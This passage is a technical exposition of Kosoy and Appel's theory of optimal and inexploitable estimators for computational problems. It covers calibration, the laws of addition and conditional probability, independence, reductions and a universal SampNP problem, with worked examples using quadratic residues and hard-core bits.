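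The predictor grows because each correction made while building it adds a copy of a test. The construction starts with any predictor and searches for a test that exploits it. It uses the output of any test it finds to correct the predictor, then searches again. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gain from one such step. If the average product of the test's output and the error is β, then shifting the estimate by β times the output lowers the squared error by at least β². An estimate between 0 and 1 has a squared error of at most 1, so after at most 1/γ² steps (10,000 for γ = 0.01), no test has an average product above γ.

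The shift is the same as in the proof that optimal estimators are inexploitable, where the corrected estimator P − tS still runs in polynomial time and so is one of the estimators that P already has to match. But if predictor size has a fixed limit, the corrected predictor may exceed it, so the best predictor within the limit may be exploitable.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that this happens only at a few sizes. They consider the neural network with n nodes that has the lowest squared error, and tests that are networks with k nodes. Correcting the predictor with such a test produces a network with n + k + 2 nodes. The lowest possible error never rises as n grows, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it can fall by more than α between n and n + k + 2 for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, a network whose error is within ε of the lowest possible is multicalibrated up to √(α +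 ε). With k = 100 and α = 0.01, there are at most 10,200 exceptions. Kosoy and Appel's bound √ε has the same form without the α, because a corrected polynomial-time estimator needs no more resources than the estimators it is compared with are allowed.

They also show, for a simpler kind of predictor, that unlucky sizes do occur. Suppose 99 people vote yes or no at random, and we estimate the probability that a majority votes yes after reading only 88 of the votes. A test can predict the direction of our error by reading the other 11 votes and outputting 1 if most of them are yes and −1 otherwise. However good our estimate is, the average product of this output and our error is at least 1/(3π), which is more than 0.1, even though the test reads only an eighth as many votes as we do. A finite version of Kosoy and Appel's theory would have to deal with such cases.

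The regularity lemma has a similar gap. As Dwork and Tankala state it, for every size s and error ε there is an imitation of size at most a constant times s/ε² that passes all tests of size s. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan also showed that the imitation can't in general be much smaller than its tests. For any size limit, they found a function that is only moderately more complex than the limit allows and has almost no correlation with any function within the limit. A test that computes this function therefore detects any imitation within the limit.

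But the counterexample requires fixing the size of the imitation before choosing the function. Dwork and Tankala start with the function and then look for a suitable size. They show that for every yes-or-no function on n bits, there is a size s, bounded by a polynomial in n, and an imitation of that size that passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰ with an error of at most 1/10. They call this imitation a supersimulator and note that its existence was implicit in the work on outcome indistinguishability.

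We can see why by considering the sizes n, n¹⁰⁰, n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, ..., each the hundredth power of the one before. The lowest possible squared error can fall noticeably only a limited number of times along this sequence. At some step it hardly falls at all, so the best predictor of the smaller size is almost as accurate as any predictor of the larger size, and no test of nearly the larger size can correct it much. But this step may come very late. Dwork and Tankala's bound on s is polynomial in n, but its exponent has about 300 digits, so it has no practical use.

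A predictor can therefore withstand tests much larger than itself, but this doesn't make it inexploitable in Kosoy and Appel's sense. The supersimulator's error stays at a constant such as 1/10, and we have to fix the exponent 100 in advance. The suitable size may also vary irregularly with n. An inexploitable estimator must withstand tests of every polynomial size at once, with an error that vanishes if the class of allowed errors requires it, and some problems have no such estimator.

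## Addition and conditional probability

An optimal estimator handles one kind of question about x. If separate programs estimate the probability that x has property A, that it has property B and that it has both, the definition does not specify how their outputs should be related. Ordinary conditional expectations obey exact laws. For example, if Y is never smaller than Z, then the expectation of Y given some information is never smaller than that of Z given the same information (Dufour, 2008). Optimal estimators obey most of the same laws, but usually only on average over the questions and up to an allowed error.

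A letter such as A stands both for a property and for its truth value, which is 1 if x has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The truth value of "A and B" is then the product AB.

### Why accurate estimates nearly obey the laws

Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. His total squared error will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. A rival who gives 0.5 to each is sure to do better, with a total of 0.5 either way, although he knows nothing more about the weather. More generally, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, for every proper scoring rule, forecasts are coherent exactly when no rival set of forecasts is sure to score better.

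An efficient algorithm can make the same improvement. Suppose no x has both property A and property B, and let p, q and r be the estimates for A, B and "A or B". By the law of addition, the gap g = p + q − r should be zero. If it isn't, we can subtract g/3 from both p and q and add g/3 to r. For example, the estimates 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 have a gap of 0.3, and the correction changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The total squared error of the three estimates falls by exactly g²/3, whatever the true answers are.

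An efficient algorithm can compute each corrected estimate by running all three programs and calculating g. So if the original estimators are optimal up to ε, the corrections can lower the three average squared errors by at most 3ε in total. The average of g² is therefore at most 9ε. With ε = 0.0001, a typical gap is 0.03 or less, although the gap for a particular x may be much larger.

### Range and certainty

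Cutting off outputs at 0 and 1 preserves optimality, as we saw when defining it, and it also preserves inexploitability. A test can output 1 when the estimate exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. Whenever it outputs 1, the estimate is too high by at least its excess over 1, so inexploitability limits this excess to an average of at most ε over all questions. The same argument works below 0. Cutting off the outputs therefore changes them so little on average that it can't help a test much.

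If the estimate p is optimal for A, then 1 − p is optimal for "not A" with the same error, because (1 − p) − (1 − A) has the same square as p − A.

In classical probability theory with finitely many outcomes, all of them possible, an event with probability 1 always happens. A question with an estimate of 1 can still be false. If a test outputs 1 when the estimate is 1 and 0 otherwise, the average of its output times the error is the share of all questions that are false and have an estimate of 1. For an inexploitable estimator, this share is at most ε. If only a small share α of the questions have an estimate of 1, up to ε/α of these may be false.

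If a statement is always true, an optimal estimator must give an estimate close to 1 for almost every case, whether or not a proof exists. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the program that always prints 1 is a perfect estimator for "x is the sum of two primes" on these numbers, so any optimal estimator must have an average squared error of at most ε. In Hacking's approach, by contrast, a reasoner has to respect an implication only after proving it.

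### Adding estimates

Kosoy and Appel state the law of addition as a way to build one estimator from two others. Suppose that P₁ and P₂ are inexploitable estimators for f₁ and f₂ on the same distribution of questions, and that t₁ and t₂ are fixed rational numbers. Then P = t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ is an inexploitable estimator for f = t₁f₁ + t₂f₂. For the proof, take any efficient test S with outputs between −1 and 1:

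(P − f)S = t₁(P₁ − f₁)S + t₂(P₂ − f₂)S

E[(P − f)S] = t₁E[(P₁ − f₁)S] + t₂E[(P₂ − f₂)S]

|E[(P − f)S]| ≤ |t₁|ε₁ + |t₂|ε₂.

The last step uses S as a test against P₁ and P₂ separately. S takes P as input, but a test against P₁ can run P₂ and calculate P from the two outputs.

When t₁ = t₂ = 1 and the two properties exclude each other, this is the usual law of addition. For properties that may overlap, the truth value of "A or B" is A + B − AB, so we add the estimates for A and B and subtract the estimate for "A and B".

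The errors of the two estimates may also cancel. Suppose x shares no factor with N = pq, and let A be the statement that x is a square modulo both primes and B the statement that it is a square modulo neither. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, the best efficient estimate for each is 1/2 if the Jacobi symbol is +1 and 0 if it is −1. Each estimate has an average squared error of 1/8, but their sum is 1 if the symbol is +1 and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the truth value of "A or B".

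Subtracting errors gives a version of iterated conditioning, another law on Dufour's list. If we average the expectation we would form with more information over what we don't yet know, we get the expectation we had with less information. The walker who has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors of a number near 7614829 gives it a 23.7% chance of being prime. If he also divides by 7, his estimate will fall to 0 for one number in seven and rise to 27.6% for the others, which still averages 23.7%.

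For estimators, greater resources play the role of more information. Let P be an inexploitable estimator that uses advice but no coin tosses, and let P′ be a uniform one for the same problem. Since P′ − P = (P′ − f) − (P − f), no uniform test can detect a pattern in the difference beyond the sum of the two allowed errors. So P′ is also an inexploitable estimator of P's output, which means the uniform algorithm's own estimate is its best guess at what the algorithm with advice will answer.

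### When the estimators are only optimal

Kosoy and Appel prove the law of addition for inexploitable estimators. If we know only that P₁ and P₂ are optimal, we cannot prove the law just by comparing squared errors, because the squared error of the sum contains the term 2E[(P₁ − f₁)(P₂ − f₂)]. This term depends on how the two errors vary together, which the optimality of each estimator does not directly limit. Following the paper, we would first convert both estimators into inexploitable ones, which increases the allowed error from ε to √ε.

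If all we need is that the sum is optimal, we can avoid this loss with a short argument that is not in the paper. Let Q be a competitor for f₁ + f₂. We split it into (Q + P₁ − P₂)/2 and (Q − P₁ + P₂)/2, which add up to Q, and compare the first part with P₁ and the second with P₂. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

E[(P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂)²] ≤ E[(Q − f₁ − f₂)²] + 2ε₁ + 2ε₂.

We can't improve the factor of 2. If both estimators give 0.51 for the same hard-core bit, each has an excess error of 0.0001. Their sum, 1.02, estimates twice the bit with an excess error of 0.0004. We still need the square root to make the sum inexploitable, and the proofs of the rules for conditional probability require inexploitable estimators.

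### Sums that grow with the size of the question

The addition law extends to any fixed number of terms, because the sum of any two allowed errors is also allowed. It can fail if the number of terms grows with k. Let Dₖ choose a random k-digit number x, and let Aᵢ mean "x has exactly i digits". For each i, the program that always answers 0 is wrong about Aᵢ only at size k = i, so its error is negligible. But at size k, exactly one of A₁ to Aₖ is true, while the k estimates add up to 0. The law fails because no single allowed error bounds the errors for every Aᵢ, even though the error for each Aᵢ is zero for every k > i.

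We can prevent this by using one estimator for all the terms. It receives the pair (i, x), with i chosen at random from 1 to k, and it must be inexploitable on these pairs. Its allowed error ε then applies to the average of the k terms, so their sum has an error of at most kε, which is negligible if ε is. But if ε is 1/(k + 1), kε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

An efficient algorithm also lacks the time to add exponentially many terms. For example, a composite number's smallest prime factor is 2, or 3, or 5, and so on up to the number's square root. These cases are mutually exclusive, but a k-digit number has too many of them for an efficient algorithm to go through. The theory therefore has no general counterpart of countable additivity, the classical law for adding the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events.

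### A statement and a stronger one

"A and B" can't be more probable than A. Let p be the estimate for A and r the estimate for "A and B", both inexploitable up to ε. Separate programs may produce an r above p for some questions. Let S be the test that outputs 1 for these questions and 0 for all others. It can exploit neither estimate by more than ε, so

E[(r − AB)S] − E[(p − A)S] ≤ 2ε.

The left-hand side equals E[(r − p)S] + E[(A − AB)S]. Neither term is negative, because r exceeds p wherever S is 1, and AB is never larger than A. So r exceeds p by at most 2ε on average over all questions, counting the excess as 0 where r ≤ p.

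We can therefore safely enforce the law exactly by replacing r with p wherever r is larger. The replacement changes r by at most 2ε on average, so the new estimator is inexploitable up to 3ε. Kosoy and Appel's result also covers quantities other than probabilities. If f always lies between s and t, we can keep the estimate for A × f between ps and pt.

*Quasi-optimal predictors* gives an earlier proof for circuits that uses subtraction. The difference p − r is a good estimate for "A but not B", and a good estimate of a probability can't be far below 0 on average.

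### Conditional probability as a separate question

Textbooks usually define the probability of B given A as the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. Kosoy and Appel find this unnatural from a Bayesian point of view, in which the conditional probability is what someone believes about B after learning A. They instead define conditional probability as an optimal estimate for B when questions come from Dₖ with the promise that A is true. The division formula must then be proved as a theorem.

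The algorithm need not be able to check the promise that a question has property A. If it can, the theorem about reweighting questions already applies, and an estimator for B that is optimal over all questions remains optimal over those with property A. If A is hard to recognise, learning that a question has it can change the best estimate.

Let α be the share of questions with property A. Let p be the estimate for A and c the estimate for B given A. The product rule says that pc is an inexploitable estimator for "A and B". The proof splits the error into two parts:

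pc − AB = (p − A)c + A(c − B).

We multiply both sides by a test S and average over all questions. Since c and S are efficient and lie between −1 and 1, their product is a test against p, so the first part contributes at most ε. The second part is zero unless A is true, so its average is α times the average of (c − B)S over the questions with property A. It therefore contributes at most ε even if the allowed error of c is as large as ε/α, and the total is at most 2ε.

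Outside A, c can take any values between 0 and 1, because the test against p covers them. What those values could mean is a question of uniqueness. Multiplying p by an ordinary estimate for B is different, because it requires A and B to be independent in a suitable sense.

### Dividing by the probability of the condition

The quotient rule starts with estimates p for A and r for "A and B", both between 0 and 1 and inexploitable up to ε. The estimate for B given A is c = r/p, or 1 if r/p exceeds 1 or p is 0.

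To prove the rule, we first replace r with p wherever r is larger. Then r = pc exactly, even where p is 0, and the identity from the product rule becomes

A(c − B) = (r − AB) − (p − A)c.

Again we multiply by a test and average. The first term on the right contributes at most 3ε, because the new r is inexploitable up to 3ε. The second term contributes at most ε. The left-hand side averages to α times the average of (c − B)S over the questions with property A. Dividing by α shows that c is inexploitable on these questions up to 4ε/α.

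We can't avoid the factor 1/α. Suppose A is easy to recognise and, among the questions where A holds, the truth of B is a hard-core bit. The best estimate for "A and B" is then 1/2 if A holds and 0 otherwise. If we raise the 1/2 to 1/2 + ε/α, the average estimate over all questions rises by only ε, so no test can gain more than about ε from the change. But dividing by p, which is 1 where A holds, gives a conditional estimate of 1/2 + ε/α. With ε = 0.001, this estimate is 0.6 if A holds for 1% of the questions, and 1 if it holds for 0.2%. If we know only that the original estimators are optimal, we have to replace ε with its square root before dividing by α.

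As with reweighted questions, how rare the condition may become depends on the class of allowed errors. In *Quasi-optimal predictors*, the allowed error only has to tend to zero, however slowly, so dividing it by even a slowly declining α could stop it from tending to zero. The quotient rule therefore assumes that the probability of the condition stays above a fixed positive constant. Kosoy tells a reader that this is a drawback of the weaker definition, since some quantities that needed only a polynomial bound now need a constant one. The product rule in the same post doesn't need this assumption, because it multiplies the conditional error by α instead of dividing by it.

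### Checking the rule on quadratic residues

Let A be "the Jacobi symbol of x is +1" and B be "x is a quadratic residue modulo N". An efficient algorithm can compute the symbol, so p is 1 for symbol +1 and 0 for symbol −1. Every quadratic residue has symbol +1, so "A and B" is equivalent to B, and r is 1/2 for symbol +1 and 0 for symbol −1. Dividing r by p gives 1/2 for symbol +1, as it should. For symbol −1 the quotient is 0/0, and the rule arbitrarily returns 1, but the promise excludes these numbers.

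The rule also works for a condition that no efficient algorithm can recognise. Now let A be "x is not a quadratic residue modulo N" and let B be "x is a square modulo neither prime". Since B implies A, "A and B" is again equivalent to B.

| Jacobi symbol | Estimate for A | Estimate for "A and B" | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both estimates are uncertain when the symbol is +1, but their quotient is exactly right. If x has symbol +1 and is not a quadratic residue modulo N, it can't be a square modulo either prime. For N = 21, nine of the twelve numbers are not quadratic residues. The quotient is correctly 1 for 5, 17 and 20 and 0 for the other six.

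Combining the rules gives Bayes' theorem. If q is the estimate for B, then pc/q, capped at 1, is an estimate for A given B. Its error is proportional to ε divided by the probability of B, since B is now the condition.

The table lists the status of each law for inexploitable estimators with allowed error ε and estimates between 0 and 1. The errors are for tests with outputs between −1 and 1.

| Law | Status | Error |
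|---|---|---|
| Estimates lie between 0 and 1 | Exact after cutting off | None |
| Estimates for A and "not A" add up to 1 | Exact if we use 1 − p for "not A" | None |
| A statement with estimate 1 is true | Can fail for single questions | Fails for at most a share ε of all questions |
| Addition of a fixed number m of terms | Holds on average | mε |
| Addition when the number of terms grows with k | Not established in general | No general bound |
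| "A and B" is no more probable than A | Holds on average, and exactly after replacement | 2ε |
| Iterated conditioning | Holds on average | 2ε |
| Product rule | Holds on average | 2ε, if c has an error of at most ε/α |
| Quotient rule | Holds on average over questions with property A | 4ε/α |

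## Independence, and carrying estimates from one problem to another

The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. For example, two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Optimal estimators obey a similar rule, but "independent" needs a new meaning because the answers they estimate are already fixed. The argument behind the rule also shows when we can turn an optimal estimator for one problem into an optimal estimator for another.

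### Independence of fixed answers

The usual definition of independence is useless for a single question, because when A and B each have a probability of 0 or 1, the probability of "A and B" always equals the product of their probabilities. Requiring A and B to be independent over a random choice of question isn't enough either.

Let N be the product of two large random primes, and choose x at random from the numbers below N that share no factor with it. Let A be the event that x is a square modulo the smaller prime, and B the event that x is a square modulo the larger one. Half of the possible values of x satisfy A, half satisfy B, and a quarter satisfy both, so A and B are independent over the choice of x.

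Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, 1/2 is also the best efficient estimate for each of them. If the Jacobi symbol of x is +1, this is the assumption itself. If the symbol is −1, multiplying x by a quadratic residue changes neither answer, and multiplying it by a non-residue with symbol +1 reverses both. Anyone who could guess either answer better than chance could therefore recognise quadratic residues.

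Multiplying the two estimates gives 1/4. But "A and B" means that x is a quadratic residue modulo N, and we saw earlier that the best estimate for that is 1/2 when the symbol is +1 and 0 when it is −1.

The product fails because the Jacobi symbol links the two answers. They are equal when the symbol is +1 and opposite when it is −1, so someone who learns whether A is true can compute the symbol and work out whether B is. Kosoy and Appel therefore informally call two answers independent when learning one gives no efficiently usable information about the other. They describe one situation where this clearly holds and prove the multiplication rule there, but they don't give a fully general definition.

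### Sampling the rest of the question

Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the two answers for a question x. Suppose that f₁(x) depends only on a part of the question, π(x), and that anyone who knows π(x) can efficiently produce random complete questions that contain it, together with their values of f₂. Then being told f₂(x) doesn't help in estimating f₁(x), because a reasoner who has seen π(x) can already produce equivalent examples.

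In the theorem, π can be any efficient algorithm that turns questions from D into questions of a second problem (E, g). There are three conditions:

- If x comes from Dₖ, then π(x) has the distribution Eₖ.
- f₁(x) = g(π(x)).
- Given y = π(x), an efficient sampler can produce a pair (x′, t). Here x′ is a random question from Dₖ with π(x′) = y, and t is a number whose average, for any given x′, is f₂(x′).

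Each condition only has to hold up to an allowed error. If P₁ is an inexploitable estimator for (E, g) and P₂ is one for (D, f₂), then P₁(π(x)) × P₂(x) is an inexploitable estimator for f₁(x) × f₂(x).

The sampler doesn't need to compute f₂(x′) exactly, as long as it produces an estimate t whose average is f₂(x′). Suppose that x′ contains a logical formula and f₂(x′) is the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. The sampler can try one random assignment and set t to 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Although t almost never equals the fraction, its average over random assignments does.

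### Why the estimates multiply

The proof begins by splitting the error of the product, as in the proof of the product rule for conditional estimates. With P₁ short for P₁(π(x)),

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

We assume all estimates and answers lie between 0 and 1. We multiply both sides by an efficient test S, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and average over all questions. In the term with P₂ − f₂, the product P₁ × S is an efficient test against P₂, so this term contributes at most P₂'s allowed error.

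The part with P₁ − f₁ is harder. We would like to treat f₂ × S as a test against P₁, but there are two obstacles. There may be no efficient way to compute f₂(x), and a test against P₁ receives only y = π(x), while S needs the whole question. The sampler removes both. We build a new test that receives y and the estimate P₁(y), runs the sampler to get x′ and t, and outputs t × S(x′). (S may also use the estimate P₁P₂, which the new test can calculate by running P₂ on x′.)

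The pair (y, x′) has the same distribution as (y, x), and t equals f₂(x′) on average, so

E[(P₁(y) − g(y)) × f₂(x) × S(x)] = E[(P₁(y) − g(y)) × t × S(x′)],

up to the sampler's error. The right-hand side is what the new test gains against P₁, and this is at most P₁'s allowed error. A test that exploited the product would therefore give us a test that exploits P₁ or P₂. The errors only add up, and no square root or division makes them larger.

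The proof may also explain why tests don't receive the estimator's coin tosses. The algorithm π may toss coins, and a test that received them would need matching coin tosses along with x′, which the sampler doesn't provide.

### Questions drawn separately

The simplest case is a question with two parts, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from two problems. Then f₁ depends only on x₁, and π discards x₂. To rebuild the full question from x₁, the sampler has to produce a random x₂ together with its answer. Kosoy and Appel prove that P₁(x₁) × P₂(x₂) is inexploitable if we can efficiently sample questions with answers for one problem and questions alone for the other.

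We need to sample x₁ because P₂ has to withstand tests that have access to x₁ as well as x₂. Suppose that a function is hard to invert for ordinary programs, but easy for a program that has the right key for each size. If x₁ always contains the key for the current size, x₁ and x₂ are still independent in the classical sense, because x₁ never varies at a given size. But a test can use x₁ to answer the question about x₂. Requiring an efficient program that samples x₁ rules this case out, because that program would also produce the key, and the function would not be hard to invert.

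With enough advice, these requirements almost disappear. Kosoy and Appel allow the sampler's advice to be random, so if the advice can be long enough to contain a question and its approximate answer, the sampler can receive a random pair and copy it out. The test built in the proof then uses random advice too, but this doesn't make the test more powerful, because at each size some fixed advice string works at least as well. With polynomial-length advice, the multiplication rule therefore holds for any two separately drawn questions whose length is bounded by a polynomial.

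### Two hard-core bits

Let f be a one-to-one one-way function. Someone chooses four random k-bit strings x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂, and announces f(x₁), y₁, f(x₂) and y₂. The best efficient estimate for each of the inner-product bits x₁·y₁ and x₂·y₂ is 1/2. We can easily sample the second problem together with its answer by choosing new strings x₂ and y₂ and computing f(x₂) and x₂·y₂.

The multiplication rule therefore gives 1/4 as an inexploitable estimate for "both bits are 1". The addition law then gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 as the estimate for "at least one bit is 1".

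Now suppose the person who chose the strings promises that at least one bit is 1. If both bits are 1, then at least one is, so the quotient rule gives (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 for "both bits are 1", the same as for two fair coins when we know at least one landed heads. The condition holds for three quarters of the questions, so the division hardly increases the allowed error. If the promise is instead that x₁·y₁ is 1, the quotient is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so learning one bit leaves the estimate for the other unchanged.

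The results are quite different if the two bits are really the same bit, because someone has put the same question twice:

| Statement | Separate questions | Same question twice |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits are 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| At least one bit is 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Both bits are 1, given that at least one is | 1/3 | 1 |

When both questions are the same, multiplying the two estimates of 1/2 gives 1/4, but the true answer averages 1/2, so a test that always outputs −1 gains 1/4 per question. The squared error of the estimate 1/4 is 5/16, compared with 1/4 for the correct estimate 1/2. The theorem doesn't apply because it needs a sampler that takes f(x) and y and produces a value of x·y that is right on average, which is impossible for a hard-core bit.

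The condition in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the two bits are x·y₁ and x·y₂, with the same hidden x but separate random strings y₁ and y₂. The condition fails because, given f(x) and y₁, we can't generate a random y₂ together with its answer x·y₂, which is hard to guess. But 1/4 is still the right estimate for "both bits are 1". Let c be 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Then c is the inner product of x with the sum of y₁ and y₂ modulo 2, so it is also a hard-core bit. The truth value of "both bits are 1" is half of (x·y₁ + x·y₂ − c), and the addition law gives (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

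### Yao's XOR lemma

Kosoy and Appel mention Yao's XOR lemma, a well-known theorem of complexity theory, as related to their results. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. According to the lemma, if a yes-or-no question is somewhat hard, the XOR of the answers to many separate questions of this kind is almost as hard to guess as a coin toss.

We can calculate the corresponding estimate with the rules above. For a bit b, the number 1 − 2b is +1 if b is 0 and −1 if b is 1. Multiplying these numbers for two bits gives the number for their XOR. If p and q are the estimates for two independent bits, the estimate r for their XOR therefore satisfies

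1 − 2r = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q).

For example, if p = q = 0.9, both factors are −0.8, their product is 0.64, and r is 0.18. Each additional bit multiplies the left-hand side by another factor between −1 and 1, so the estimate usually moves closer to 1/2.

For quadratic residues, the factor is 1 if the Jacobi symbol is −1 and 0 if it is +1. The estimate for the XOR of ten such answers is therefore 0 if all ten symbols are −1 and 1/2 otherwise. All ten are −1 with probability 1/1024, so the best efficient guess is right with probability about 1/2 + 1/2048.

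We can compare this with the bound in *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (2010). If every circuit of a certain size gets a single answer right with probability below 1 − δ/2, then circuits smaller by a polynomial factor get the XOR of k answers right with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − δ)ᵏ + ε. The polynomial factor depends on k, 1/ε and the length of the questions. The best efficient guess about a single quadratic residue is right three quarters of the time, so δ is about 1/2. For ten answers, the bound is about 1/2 + 1/1024 + ε, slightly above the actual value.

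The lemma is difficult to prove because an algorithm that sees all the questions need not treat them separately. *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds* (2022) deals with this difficulty for two players who each hold half of every question and exchange messages. The simple calculation for two bits works only because certain terms cancel when the bits are independent, but the players' messages can make them correlated. Kosoy and Appel's proof deals with the same difficulty by using the sampler to replace one of the questions, which doesn't noticeably change a test's average gain even if the test uses both questions at once.

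Yao's lemma limits the success of every algorithm, even if nobody knows an optimal estimator for the individual questions. The multiplication rule requires such estimators, but it gives the estimate itself, which can vary between sets of questions.

### A translation that destroys optimality

Complexity theorists often solve a problem by translating it into another. In the simplest kind of translation, called a Karp reduction, an efficient algorithm π turns each question x into a question π(x) with the same answer, so anyone who can answer π(x) can also answer x. In average-case complexity, π must also avoid turning common questions into rare ones, because an algorithm that is right on average may be wrong about the rare ones.

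This isn't enough for optimal estimators. Suppose we are given two random k-bit strings, x and y, and asked whether x·y is 1. We can compute the answer directly. Now let π replace x with f(x), where f is a one-to-one one-way function. The translated question, which provides f(x) and y, has the same answer, and the translated questions have exactly the same distribution as those in the hard-core bit problem. So π is a valid average-case reduction.

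The constant 1/2 is optimal for the translated problem, but on the original problem it has a squared error of 1/4, while computing x·y has an error of 0. An exact algorithm for the hard-core bit would also work for the original problem. But an optimal estimator is only as accurate as its own problem allows, and the translation made the problem hard by throwing away x.

### Pseudo-invertible reductions

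Kosoy and Appel therefore also require an efficient sampler that, given a translated question y, produces a random original question from those that π turns into y, with the right probabilities. They call a translation with this property pseudo-invertible. The sampler doesn't have to find the question we started from. The translation in the last example isn't pseudo-invertible, because f(x) has only one original and finding it means inverting f.

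If P is optimal for the translated problem, then P(π(x)) is optimal for the original one. To prove this, let Q be any efficient competitor for the original problem. We turn it into a competitor for the translated problem, which receives y, samples an original x′ and returns Q(x′). Since P is optimal,

E[(P(y) − g(y))²] ≤ E[(Q(x′) − g(y))²] + ε.

If y is the translation of a random x, then x′ has the same distribution as x, and g(y) is the true answer f(x′). The average on the right is therefore Q's squared error on the original problem. The average on the left is the squared error of P(π(x)), so Q's error can be at most ε lower. As before, we have to add the errors of the translation and the sampler to this bound.

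The same holds for inexploitable estimators, where it follows immediately from the multiplication rule. We set f₂ to 1 for every question and use the constant 1 as its estimator. The sampler then only has to produce questions, because their answer under f₂ is always 1. Kosoy and Appel prove the two versions separately because converting one kind of estimator to the other would enlarge the allowed error to its square root.

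Quadratic residues modulo N provide an example of a pseudo-invertible translation. We choose a random number r that shares no factor with N and replace x with xr², reduced modulo N. The new number is a quadratic residue exactly when x is. We can also go backwards, multiplying the new number by another random square to sample an x that could have produced it. So if P is an optimal estimator, then running P on xr² is also optimal.

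This translation removes peculiar answers to individual numbers. Suppose someone alters P to return 0.9 for one particular number. The new estimator treats all numbers within each of the four groups alike, because xr² is equally likely to be any number in the group of x. It therefore returns the altered answer with only negligible probability, whatever the input.

An early forum post on the theory, *Optimal predictors for global probability measures*, contains a version of the definition that predates the paper. Kosoy and Appel leave aside Cook reductions, in which an algorithm may request answers to several instances of the second problem, choosing each instance based on earlier answers.

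### Translations that are right on average

A randomized translation may also preserve the answer only on average. Another forum post, *Stability of optimal predictor schemes under a broader class of reductions*, introduced such translations, and Kosoy and Appel include a version in their paper.

Suppose again that the question is a logical formula and the answer is the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. We translate the question by attaching a random assignment to the formula and asking whether that assignment satisfies it. The new answer is 0 or 1, so it usually differs from the old one, but its average over the random assignments equals the old answer. The formula is easy to recover because it is part of the new question.

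We estimate the original answer by translating the question many times, estimating each new answer and averaging the estimates. Here we can compute each new answer exactly, so this is the usual method of trying random assignments.

With m translations, the average typically differs from the true fraction by at most about 1/√m, and Kosoy and Appel's theorem applies only if an error of 1/√m is allowed. If errors up to a constant times 1/(k + 1) are allowed, about (k + 1)² translations are enough, or roughly 10,000 at k = 100. The theorem does not apply if errors must be negligible, because m would have to grow faster than every polynomial.

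### A universal problem

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. The best-known examples are the complete problems for NP. For average-case problems, we must also specify which distributions of questions we allow. *Average-Case Complexity* explains that a theory of completeness can't allow every distribution. According to *Inaccessible Entropy II* (2021), there are distributions for which a problem is easy on average only if it is easy in the worst case, but no efficient program can produce questions from them. The usual class, SampNP, consists of the problems in NP whose questions an efficient program can produce at random.

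Kosoy and Appel adapt a standard construction to show that SampNP has a complete problem under pseudo-invertible reductions. In a simple version, each question of size k has four parts:

- a string b of k random bits, which we read as a program for checking proofs, followed by meaningless padding
- the number k, which serves as a time limit
- a string a of k random bits, which we read as a program for producing questions, again followed by padding
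- the string x that program a outputs when it runs for k steps with k random bits as its coin tosses.

The answer is 1 if there is a k-bit string that program b accepts as a proof for x within k steps. Otherwise, including when b doesn't begin with a valid program, the answer is 0. This problem belongs to SampNP itself because we can produce its questions by choosing random bits and running program a, and every "yes" has a proof that we can check quickly.

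We translate another problem from SampNP using the two programs that define it, one that checks proofs of its "yes" answers and one that produces its questions. The translation of a question x of size k consists of the checking program with random padding, a larger size p(k), the question-producing program with random padding, and x. The polynomial p must be large enough for both programs to finish in time. The question-producing program can compute k from p(k), so it still produces questions of the right size.

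The reverse direction is easy because the sampler only has to copy x, which is the last part of the translated question. This would not work for a translation that hid x, such as the one that replaced x with f(x).

The translated questions are only a small part of the universal problem. If each of the two programs is 100 bits long, only a fraction 2⁻²⁰⁰ of all universal questions have b and a beginning with them. But this fraction is the same at every size large enough to hold the programs, and an efficient algorithm can recognise these questions by checking the first 100 bits of each string. By the theorem about reweighting questions, an estimator that is optimal for the whole universal problem is therefore also optimal for this part, with an allowed error that is larger by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. For inexploitable estimators, this step needs no advice.

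If the universal problem has an optimal estimator, so does every problem in SampNP, provided that the resource bound and the class of allowed errors are suitable. In particular, an allowed error must still be allowed after we replace k with p(k). Negligible errors meet this condition.

The construction also works for other classes. For example, setting the answer to 1 when program b accepts x within 2ᵏ steps gives a universal problem for exponential time. The forum post *Towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes* constructs a complete problem for this class.

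The theory ignores the factor of 2²⁰⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, because it is a constant, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the universal estimator for a particular problem. The theorem guarantees nothing about that problem until the error on the universal problem falls below 2⁻²⁰⁰, and longer programs require an even smaller error.

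## Which problems have an optimal estimator

In the worked examples, we could write down an optimal estimator and prove, sometimes under an assumption, that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better. This is impossible for a problem that has no best efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Appel address this by defining a class of allowed errors for which every problem has an optimal estimator with a short advice string, and many problems have one that needs no advice.

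### When more time always helps

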